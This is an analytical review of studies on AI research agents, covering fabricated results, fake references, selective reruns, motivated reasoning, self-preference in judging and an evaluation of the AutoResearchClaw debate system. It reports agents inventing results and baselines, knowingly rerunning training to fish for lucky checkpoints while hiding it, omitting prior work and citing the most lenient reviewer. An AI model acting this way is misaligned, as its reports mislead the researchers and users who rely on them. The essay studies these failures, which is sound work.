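In *Into the Unknown*, scientists chose the research questions, so an agent that replaced a hard question with an easier one broke the rules. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a field, such as computer vision or compiler optimisation, and let them find their own topics. Three coding agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, 117 in total. The agents were Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.4), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5). All three ran older models than those in Lee and colleagues' study.

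Two of the researchers inspected every paper together with its code and results.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts the agent's files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake or faulty references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the contradictions in the first row "fabricated results", but they also count settings in the text that differ from those in the code, so the row includes more than invented results. Kimi Code did invent results, and it reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when its experiments failed. The two inspectors assessed each paper jointly, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed separately, but a gap between 5% and 77% is too wide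 for that to matter much.

Codex's low rate seems connected to how little it claimed. Empirical studies made up 87% of its papers, 28% of its titles were questions, and it often presented a paper as a pilot or feasibility study. It planned fewer than half as many experiments as Kimi Code, which presented 79% of its papers as new methods and then failed to carry out much of what it had planned. A pilot study with one dataset and an uncertain result is weak evidence, but it isn't an overstatement if the agent calls it a pilot study, so the 41% of Codex papers with limited experiments isn't a rate of overstatement. Avoiding contradictions also doesn't make a paper useful, and Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

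They also found that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own literature reviews mentioned newer ones. Such a comparison can show a real improvement and still give a false impression of how good the method is.

Reviewers who see only the manuscript may rate it too highly. Zhang and colleagues ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that scores manuscripts on the ten-point scale of the machine learning conference ICLR. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the averages for human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). When the three coding agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and results, Claude Code's average dropped by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42. The reviewers and guidelines were also different, so access to the files may not explain all of either drop.

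The Stanford tool is also a weak judge of quality in human-written papers. ICLR's human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on average, while the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. A good score from a reviewer that sees only the manuscript therefore does little to rule out overstated findings, whether an agent or a person wrote the paper.

### Keeping the best of many runs

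The judge in *Into the Unknown* rarely recorded selective reporting, but it was the main problem in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and the agents had no internet access.

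After struggling to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention its own reruns.

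Such a search can have a large effect. Suppose the new method in the invented classifier example is no better than the baseline, and the measured difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. An agent that makes ten comparisons and keeps the best will report an average gain of about 1.4 points (1.54 standard deviations, the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution).

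Once Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's method showed no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training, apparently because it copied existing methods. In their write-ups, both agents described their methods' mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups misled by omitting that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, though nothing in them was directly untrue.

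The same two models took part in *Into the Unknown*, where GPT-5.6 Sol had no paper with misleading conclusions. The contrast may be due to the goal, because Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which gives an agent a reason to keep the luckiest run, while many of Lee and colleagues' problems had no single score to raise. The audits also differed, since Owen and Bye drew on what the agents wrote during the work, including their reasons for the reruns. Epoch AI's test shows that capable agents will knowingly keep a lucky run, but it can't show how often, because it had only one task and one main submission from each model.

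Newer models still produced misleading write-ups. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, achieved the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its report did not mention the method, although the model had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a different change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. Checking the scores would not expose these overstatements about where a result came from.

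### When the original researchers review the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent was given the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The papers' own authors, who were best placed to notice an empty claim, then reviewed what it produced. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a Chinese-language report by Nature Portfolio.

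The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agent's weaknesses were in judgement rather than engineering. It settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when a method failed, and a second model in different agent software did the same. The agent did run hundreds of experiments in a few days without human help, and it caught its own fabrications. Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, it didn't exploit loopholes to raise its scores.

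As its methods failed, the agent narrowed its conclusions until they no longer meant much. That is close to the opposite of overstating, and it resembles the runs in which Lee and colleagues' agents documented a shortfall and moved on. Narrowing a claim can make it fit the evidence but also leave it useless. Some outside experts quoted by Huxiu thought tighter constraints on the agent would have solved part of the problem. Two papers are also a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge a rival attempt at it harshly.

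The agent was less careful about the quality of its own paper. It had access to several automated review tools. Over ten rounds of revision on one of the papers, its self-review never recommended acceptance and usually gave a "weak reject", while the human experts rejected the work outright. The trade magazine R&D World reports that the reviews included many of the objections the experts later made, but that the agent largely failed to act on them. When the tools disagreed, the agent gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited that tool's verdict in its final reports.

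## Why a single agent leans towards a positive conclusion

Liu and colleagues justify AutoResearchClaw's debates by arguing that a single agent tends to confirm its own hypotheses, because the model that proposes an idea "has no structural incentive to disconfirm it". This claim is an argument rather than a measured result. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) similarly argues that self-critique bias is "structurally inevitable" in debates where every participant runs on the same model. But Eze also calls the problem a conceptual risk, and did not test a panel of different models.

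An agent's "incentive" to reach a positive conclusion could refer to several mechanisms. The agent may expect its hypothesis to be true, or it may judge its own work too kindly. It may have learned the style of published papers, which favour positive results. Its training and instructions may also encourage a finished, confident paper. Experiments on data analysis support the role of expectations and instructions. Experiments on self-review mostly concern code and short answers, so applying them to overstated findings is partly an inference. The evidence for learned style and training rewards is more indirect.

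### Expecting a particular answer

An analyst who already thinks a claim is likely can reasonably accept it on weaker evidence. If agents do this, they should draw different conclusions from the same numbers when the description of the data changes. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested this on three topics: a possible cause of cancer, election fraud, and the outcome of a future war.

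Yang first measured what each agent expected. For the cancer topic, the three claims were that COVID-19 vaccination, an unnamed "exposure X" and regular alcohol use each raise the risk of pharyngeal (throat) cancer. The agent saw two claims at a time and chose the more likely one. Different wordings and orders gave 162 comparisons per topic. Yang converted these into a score θ for each claim using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing claim *j* over claim *k* is e^θj / (e^θj + e^θk). All four agents rated alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

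The agents then analysed 20,000 synthetic health records, which were identical under all three descriptions except for the name of the exposure. In every dataset the exposure raised the risk of cancer, with an odds ratio (the odds of cancer with the exposure divided by the odds without it) of about 1.8 to 1.9. To find this, an agent had to adjust for differences between people that existed before the exposure. The records also included clinic visits and medications from the follow-up period, which the exposure could have affected. Adjusting for those as well makes the harm look smaller and can hide it completely.

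Yang ran four agents (on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) five times on each of ten datasets per topic, under each of three descriptions, for a total of 1,800 runs. In the cancer task, every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that the exposure was harmful 70 to 88 percentage points more often when it was called alcohol than when it was called vaccination. GLM-5.2 reported harm in all of its alcohol runs and 12% of its vaccination runs. The other topics showed a similar but weaker pattern. Agents estimated more fraud when the election was described as Venezuelan rather than American, and gave an attacker better odds when Turkey was attacking Cyprus than when China was attacking Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers depended on the description only in the election task.

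The exposure in this cancer task was harmful, so the wrong answers were missed effects. Yang therefore added a second version, with 600 runs, in which the exposure had no effect. The table shows how often each agent still concluded that it caused cancer.

| | Vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
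| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% |

All of these are false positives. Averaged over the four agents, the rate rises from 11.5% for vaccination to 44% for alcohol, so an expectation can produce a finding that isn't there. Expectations can't be the whole explanation, though. The average rate was 32.5% for "exposure X", about which an agent has little reason to hold a strong opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers followed its expectations least, but it still had the highest false-positive rate for vaccination.

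The agents' estimates differed much less between vaccination and alcohol than their conclusions did. Gemini's average odds ratio was 1.08 for vaccination and 1.13 for alcohol, and Claude's was nearly the same for both. Claude nevertheless reported harm in 24% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. It drew a stronger conclusion from a similarly weak result when it already found that conclusion plausible.

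### Reasonable priors and motivated reasoning

Using a prior belief can be reasonable. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, and someone who knows this should need less evidence than someone testing a vaccine. Yang's instructions also required a yes or a no, so an agent with an uncertain result had to guess, and a good guess uses background knowledge. But a user who asks what a dataset shows may get an answer that depends partly on beliefs they didn't supply and can't see in the final report.

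Motivated reasoning is harder to defend. Yang defines it as searching for or judging evidence selectively to favor the expected conclusion. It can lead to the same answer as a reasonable use of priors, so Yang looked at how the agents reached their answers. The two versions of the cancer task make this possible because the mistaken adjustment hides real harm in one version and creates the appearance of harm in the other, where there is none.

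If an agent studying vaccination has a causal reason to adjust for follow-up visits, even a mistaken one, it should adjust for them in both versions. If it adjusts only when the result suits its expectations, it is probably choosing the analysis by its result. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent's preferred analysis included the mistaken adjustment.

| | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccination | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccination |
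|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 chose the mistaken adjustment in 72% of the vaccination runs where it made a real harm look smaller, and in none of the runs where it would have made a harmless vaccine look dangerous. Claude's choices followed the same pattern for vaccination. But Claude never used the adjustment to make harmless alcohol look harmful, so its false positives about alcohol seem more likely to come from accepting weaker evidence for a plausible claim.

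Yang also counted the commands each agent ran after first fitting the correct analysis. When the harm was real, all four agents ran more commands if the exposure was vaccination rather than alcohol, as expected if unwelcome results prompt more searching. When there was no harm, three of the four ran more for alcohol. Some of these differences are tiny (Claude averaged 1.65 commands for alcohol and 1.52 for vaccination), so the choice of analysis is better evidence. Yang calls the case for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right because the pattern is clear in only two or three agents on one task.

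Clearer instructions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Yang told GLM-5.2 that the goal was the exposure's total causal effect, and its rate of correctly reporting the vaccine's harm rose from 12% to 28%. It rose to 46% when Yang also stated that the follow-up measures came after the exposure. The rate for alcohol stayed at 100%.

### What earlier research leads an agent to expect

An agent's expectations can also come from what it has just read. Liu gave three agents the same 160 simulated return histories and added an optimistic sentence, a sceptical sentence or neither to the instructions. The optimistic sentence said that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal, and the sceptical one said that timing the market was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent concluded that its model would beat the benchmark.

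| | Sceptical sentence | No added sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The 40-point difference for Sol is between two opposite sentences, each of which moved Sol about 20 points from its usual rate. Many of the histories contained a real signal, so these are not false-positive rates. But the optimistic sentence also raised the number of positive conclusions in histories with no real signal.

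Liu ran this experiment on the earlier data in which stretches of returns repeated. Some of Terra's models exploited the repetition, in 17 runs after the optimistic sentence and 5 after the sceptical one. When Liu recoded all of these runs in the way least favourable to the effect, the gap between Terra's two rates shrank from 53 points to 42, which is still large.

Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, saw only a modest effect when they told agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Their agents all had to estimate a specified quantity, whereas Liu's decided how much evidence was enough. A hint may matter more when agents set that standard themselves, as research agents usually do. Research agents also read the literature before running experiments, and since most papers report that something worked, this reading could have the same effect as Liu's optimistic sentence. An agent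 that proposes a hypothesis presumably also rates it as fairly likely. These last two points are inferences, because Yang and Liu supplied the questions.

### Reviewing its own work

The agents in Lee and colleagues' audit usually checked their own work leniently, but we can't tell from the logs whether they would have been stricter with someone else's. To find out, an experimenter has to give the same work to different reviewers. A fresh session with the same model should help if the leniency comes from the conversation in which the agent did the work, but only a different model will help if the model itself tends to miss certain errors or favor certain kinds of work.

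In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models were worse at telling working code from failing code when they rated it in the conversation where they had written it. Models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. In a fresh conversation, a model rated a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time (an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 would be guessing). The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the fix in the same response in which it had written it, and to 0.92 when it rated the fix one turn later.

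The drop came mainly from higher ratings for fixes that didn't work. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, so the cause seems to be the model's own earlier output in the conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code written by GPT-5, the figure stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as Sonnet's own. This bias would do the most harm in research, where weak results most need strict review. But the models tested are now old (the newest was GPT-5), and rating a bug fix is much simpler than judging whether a conclusion goes beyond the data.

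A fresh session made less difference when the reviewer had to find specific errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a reviewer of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that the same model had written, with five errors planted in each. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other companies as reviewers. F1 combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

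| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |

Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* had also reported that a fresh session beat a single same-session review (p = 0.008), but that test used only the first of three runs. Song later found that 92% of the error descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded the run because the descriptions may not have been the model's own output. When the remaining runs are averaged, the difference is not significant (p = 0.26).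 Including the suspect run would have given p = 0.043, so the claim had depended on data that nobody could verify.

The scoring may also have hidden an advantage of fresh-session reviews. The planted errors were described in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so a keyword-matching program could easily have undercounted the errors they found.

Using a different model seemed to help more. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so Song can't tell whether the mixed pair did better because it combined two models or because it included GPT-5.4.

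Khullar and colleagues' result may be compatible with Song's, because theirs concerns the overall rating and Song's concerns the list of problems. An agent could notice most of the faults in its own work and still rate it too highly. The agent in the shadow evaluation behaved a little like this. Its automated reviews raised many of the same objections as the experts, but it largely failed to act on them.

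### Preferring its own answers

A reviewer in a fresh session still has some things in common with the author. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank from the seven other models and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. A positive difference means that the model placed its own answer closer to the top than the others did on average.

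All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and the small model Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest, at 0.32. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average by only 0.09 places, so the models were probably responding to features of the answers, such as style or the kind of reasoning. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so it is not known whether the models' rankings of their own answers were more or less accurate than the other judges' rankings. The bias also depends on the measure used. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but gave them lower scores.

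Some apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong may not recognise the right answer, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. If the judge chose that one just as often, it wasn't favouring itself. Across four earlier experiments they reproduced, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant after this correction.

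Roytburg and colleagues used older models, and uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for some of Ansari and colleagues' results. An unsure judge should tend to rank answers closer to the middle. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers almost a full place higher than the other models did, even though they were already the panel's favourites.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection, which fits the idea that self-preference normally depends on style. When selections were labelled as the judges' own, the judges gave them higher scores, whoever had made them. Labels had a weaker effect in Khullar and colleagues' and Ansari and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the tasks differed.

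Together, these experiments make it likely that an agent overrates its own work, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the task. None of them asked a reviewer whether a paper's conclusion was stronger than its results, so it is only a well-supported guess that the same bias affects how agents check their own work for overstated findings.

### Habits learned from published papers

Language models learn from human writing, in which researchers often overstate weak findings. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 medical trials whose main result was not significant. It found "spin", meaning presentation that makes the treatment look beneficial anyway or draws attention away from the non-significant result, in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the full papers.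 A later paper, *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%), often because the authors emphasised a change within the treated group or the one significant outcome among several.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a breast cancer trial. The disease progressed at a similar rate under both treatments (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it. A neutral rewrite stated that the new treatment was not more effective. The original would leave many readers with the wrong impression even if every number in it were correct.

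Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 such abstracts, each in a version with spin and a neutral version, and asked them to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. In an earlier study, human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the spun version. Every model showed a larger increase, even those that were good at identifying spin when asked to look for it.

The models also passed spin on when they summarised the abstracts in plain language. Three judge models rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher on average after reading summaries of the spun abstracts than after reading summaries of the versions without spin. The judges were themselves susceptible to spin, which probably exaggerates the effect, but some spin must have survived in the summaries for them to react to it.

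This is good evidence that models from 2024 and earlier could pick up spin from a text they were given. It is weaker evidence on whether they add spin to their own results. In Balani and Panda's experiment, a model that received a neutral summary of null results almost never misstated them. A research agent may therefore pick up more spin from the papers it reads during a project than from habits learned in training. To measure the effect of training, someone would have to train similar models on papers with and without spin, then have them report the same null results. Until then, the idea that models learn spin in training is only an inference from the spin in papers written by people.

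### Instructions and training that reward a finished paper

Instructions can push an agent towards a positive conclusion. Fa and Culjak's two agents each found the vitamin D result it was told to find, although this was a single demonstration with one run per agent. Bertran and colleagues' larger experiment with opposing instructions also supports this.

Few users would give an agent such blunt orders, but ordinary instructions can contain a milder version. For example, Liu asked for a model that would beat a benchmark, and Epoch AI asked for a higher score. AutoResearchClaw's "anti-hedging rules" could have a similar effect at the writing stage. An ablation that removed only those rules would show how large the effect is.

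Fa and Culjak also argue that habits that work well in programming may fail in science. A coding agent can run its program against tests, and each failure rules out a wrong program, so repeated attempts tend to bring it closer to a working one. An agent analysing a fixed dataset has no test of whether its conclusion is true. It can keep changing the analysis until the result looks convincing, and each attempt adds another explanation that the data seem to support. If it treats a significant p-value like a passed test, it will stop there whether or not the conclusion is true.

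Training could strengthen this habit. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well with a human or automated grader. If the grader sees only the finished paper, it can't penalise the model for leaving out runs, and a confident paper may score higher than a cautious one with the same results. This is plausible, but the experiments described here compared finished models and did not vary their training rewards. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a grader that sees only the paper and one with a grader that also sees the logs, and compare their false-positive rates on data with no effect.

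Differences between models suggest that the lean towards positive conclusions can change. Yang read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and found that the model often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the results matched its expectations. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Claude Opus 5 in Lee and colleagues' audit, but Anthropic could have changed many things between the two versions, and the audit can't show which changes mattered.

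## A direct comparison: AutoResearchClaw and single-agent systems

One way to counter a model's tendency to overrate its own findings is to have other instances of it raise objections. AutoResearchClaw does this before and after each project's experiments. Liu and colleagues compared it with two single-agent systems, and it scored much higher for its analysis of results. They attribute the lead to debate and to the registry of measured values. They also write that the analysis in AI Scientist v2, the successor to Sakana AI's early paper-writing system, "tends to oversell weak findings without cross-examination".

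The scores are good evidence that AutoResearchClaw as a whole does better on its developers' own benchmark. They are much weaker evidence that debate reduces overselling, because none of them counts overstated claims and the systems differ in many ways besides debate.

### Two panels and a decision

Before the experiments, a panel chooses the hypotheses. An Innovator proposes risky ideas, a Pragmatist checks whether the hardware and time budget allow them, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses and confounds (other differences that could explain a result). A synthesizer, another model instance, turns their contributions into two to four hypotheses. Each hypothesis needs a measurable prediction, a condition that would count as failure, and a list of baselines.

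After the experiments, a different panel discusses the results. An Optimist picks out the strongest findings. A Skeptic questions whether they are statistically significant and looks for confounds. A Methodologist checks whether the work is reproducible and whether test data leaked into training. A synthesizer then writes an assessment that separates supported claims from unsupported ones and includes a verdict on each hypothesis, effect sizes, and a quality rating from 1 to 10. Only then does the system start drafting the paper.

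In the invented classifier example, the Skeptic could point out that the baseline won on one seed, and the Methodologist could point out that the baseline was untuned. A good synthesizer would then call the hypothesis inconclusive. But the synthesizer is a single model that chooses which objections to keep, and the model that drafts the paper can still leave those out.

The system then decides whether to proceed to the paper, refine the experiment (up to ten times) or pivot (up to twice). It pivots if the approach looks fundamentally flawed, going back to choose new hypotheses. In the published algorithm, the system writes the paper once it reaches either limit, even if it last decided that the results were too weak. Whether the paper describes a weak result honestly therefore depends on the assessment and the draft.

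In the main comparison, every system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex. The Skeptic was therefore the same model as the Optimist with different instructions, which is the arrangement Eze warns about. Liu and colleagues also tested panels of different sizes. With two debaters, the discussion became a simple argument for and against, and the hypotheses were 23% less varied than with three. Going from three debaters to five made the hypotheses 8% more varied but used 67% more tokens. These tests measured the variety of the hypotheses, so they don't show whether a panel of three reaches more accurate conclusions.

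### What ARC-Bench rewards

Liu and colleagues built their own benchmark, ARC-Bench, for the comparison. It centres on 25 machine learning topics, each small enough to run on a single processor core in under ten minutes. One topic is whether the choice of dropout method affects a neural network's calibration (how well its stated probabilities match actual frequencies) more than its accuracy. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise the data.

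The dataset card, *ARC Bench*, lists three hypotheses for this topic. The first is that Monte Carlo dropout will have a lower calibration error than standard dropout on at least two of three datasets, averaged over at least five seeds. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout's random switching on during testing and averages several predictions. Because every topic comes with hypotheses like this one, the panel that normally invents them probably had less influence here than it would in an open-ended project.

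The judge awards 25 points for the code, 25 for running it successfully, and 50 for Result Analysis. On the dropout topic, the 50 points break down as follows:

| Result Analysis criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Compares calibration under Monte Carlo and standard dropout, and conveys whether the first hypothesis is supported, refuted or inconclusive | 20 |
| Discusses whether the differences in accuracy are small | 10 |
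| Compares calibration with and without dropout | 10 |
| Describes the setup, the main numbers and the outcome for each hypothesis, with suitable caveats | 10 |

Two AI reviewers grade each submission separately. If their scores on a criterion differ by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, that criterion gets a further review. A fabricated number or a verdict that contradicts the data lowers the score on the relevant criterion to between 0.1 and 0.3.

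These rules penalise fabrication and reversed verdicts heavily, but they could leave much overstatement unpenalised. If the two kinds of dropout were equally well calibrated, Monte Carlo dropout would still score better on any one dataset about half the time, and on at least two of three independent datasets also about half the time (3/8 + 1/8). An agent would therefore have an even chance of finding the first hypothesis "supported" when there was no effect.

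The reviewers grade whether the evidence points in the stated direction, and here it would. They consider caveats about seeds or the range of datasets mainly under the last criterion, which is worth 10 points and also covers several other things. An agent that presented a chance difference as a finding might therefore lose very few points.

### The scores

All scores run from 0 to 1. CoPilot, the guided version of AutoResearchClaw, receives expert advice at six points in the project. AIDE-ML is a coding agent that searches for better versions of a program.

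| System | Result Analysis | Overall | Execution | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw, guided | 0.523 | 0.648 | 0.578 | 0.968 |
| AutoResearchClaw, automatic | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.562 | 0.938 |
| AIDE-ML | 0.336 | 0.511 | 0.415 | 0.958 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.261 | 0.419 | 0.442 | 0.712 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise a 100% improvement over AI Scientist v2 in Result Analysis, but that figure is for the guided version of AutoResearchClaw. The automatic version is the fairer comparison because AI Scientist v2 worked without guidance. In Result Analysis, the automatic version leads AI Scientist v2 by 69% and AIDE-ML by 32%, though it earned less than half of the available credit. The headline overall gain of 54.7% also uses the guided version, and the automatic version gains 42%.

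Failed runs explain part of the 69% lead. The automatic version produced no valid results on two topics, and AI Scientist v2 produced none on six. A system that runs out of time before it starts writing can score at most 0.1 for Result Analysis. If every failed run scored 0.1, the averages on the remaining topics would be 0.47 for the automatic version and 0.31 for AI Scientist v2, a lead of 51%. If every failed run scored zero, the lead would be 40%.

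This correction is rough because the failures may not all have been timeouts, and AI Scientist v2's 19 remaining topics were probably easier on average than AutoResearchClaw's 23, which would make the corrected lead too small. Still, some of AutoResearchClaw's apparent advantage in analysis seems to come from finishing more experiments. Liu and colleagues attribute its higher completion rate to its automatic repair of failed code, which has little to do with how sceptically it interprets results.

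The rubric also favours the kind of report that AutoResearchClaw is built to write. The system's prompts require a verdict on each hypothesis, and its registry blocks numbers that it can't match to a measurement. The rubric gives points for both features. Both are good in a paper, so the scores still have some meaning. But AI Scientist v2 could lose points for leaving out a formal verdict even if its conclusions were suitably cautious, and AutoResearchClaw could gain points for a clear verdict based on noise.

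AIDE-ML scored 29% higher than AI Scientist v2 for analysis, and both are single-agent systems, so design differences other than debate can evidently produce a gap of that size. To test the claim about overselling directly, someone would have to hide which system wrote each conclusion, then count how many from each system go beyond the recorded results.

Liu and colleagues also report scores on 20 topics from physics, biology and statistics, where the guided version averaged 0.867 and neither AIDE-ML nor AI Scientist v2 reached 0.1. Both scored zero in physics and biology because their environments lacked the specialised software, so those scores don't measure how they analyse results. On the statistics topics, which every system could run, the guided version scored 0.898, AIDE-ML 0.452 and AI Scientist v2 0.418.

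The 0.898 leaves out one of AutoResearchClaw's three statistics runs, which failed a check for missing files. The overall figure of 0.867 is also hard to reconcile with 20 topics, because weighting the guided version's three field averages by the number of topics in each field gives about 0.70. The 0.867 matches an average over only ten runs (seven in biology, two in statistics and one in physics).

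### Switching debate off

The ablation is better evidence about debate because it compares AutoResearchClaw with versions of itself. Liu and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time and ran each version automatically on the same ten topics, three times per topic. They kept the best paper from the three runs and scored it from 1 to 10, counting a score of 5 or more as an acceptance.

| Version | Topics with a finished paper | Average quality of finished papers | Acceptances |
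|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| Without debate | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Without automatic repair | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
| Without lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| Without verification | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |
| Without debate or automatic repair | 4 | 3.47 | 0 |

Removing debate lowered the average by 1.37 points, more than removing any other single mechanism. The reported p-value is 0.003, which would remain significant after correcting for all five comparisons. Both versions finished all ten topics, so a difference in completion can't explain the drop. This is fairly good evidence that something about the debates improves the papers.

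It's less clear how debate helps. The version without debate lacks both panels, so we can't tell whether quality fell because the hypotheses were worse or because no agent challenged the results. Liu and colleagues credit both the Pragmatist, which filters out infeasible hypotheses, and the Skeptic. Only the Skeptic's role bears directly on overstating. If most of the gain came from choosing more feasible experiments, debate could improve the papers without making their conclusions more careful.

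Debate also gives the system more computation, because three debaters and a synthesizer do work that a single instance would otherwise do. A useful control would have one instance review its own analysis using the same number of tokens. Liu and colleagues describe the verdicts as something that debate "forces", but the table also lacks a version that keeps the debates and drops the required verdict on each hypothesis, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that requirement.

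Keeping the best of three runs makes the results harder to interpret. In a separate experiment with single runs, the automatic system finished papers on eight of the ten topics, and those papers averaged 4.03. The best-of-three average of 5.62 is 1.59 points higher, so choosing the best run may matter as much as debate does. The ablation is a fair comparison because it treats every version the same way, but its scores reflect good attempts, and a user who runs the system once will usually get a worse result.

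Debate could raise the best-of-three score by making scores vary more between runs, without raising their average. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For greater variation alone to produce a gain of 1.37 points, debate would have to raise the standard deviation by about 1.6 points. That would be a large change on a ten-point scale, so variation probably isn't the whole explanation.

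Without verification, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but Liu and colleagues inspected the papers by hand and found that three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The number of accepted papers without such values fell from three to two. If a paper with invented values can score 5 or more, one that overstates a real result presumably can too, so a higher quality score for the version with debate is weak evidence that its papers overstate less.

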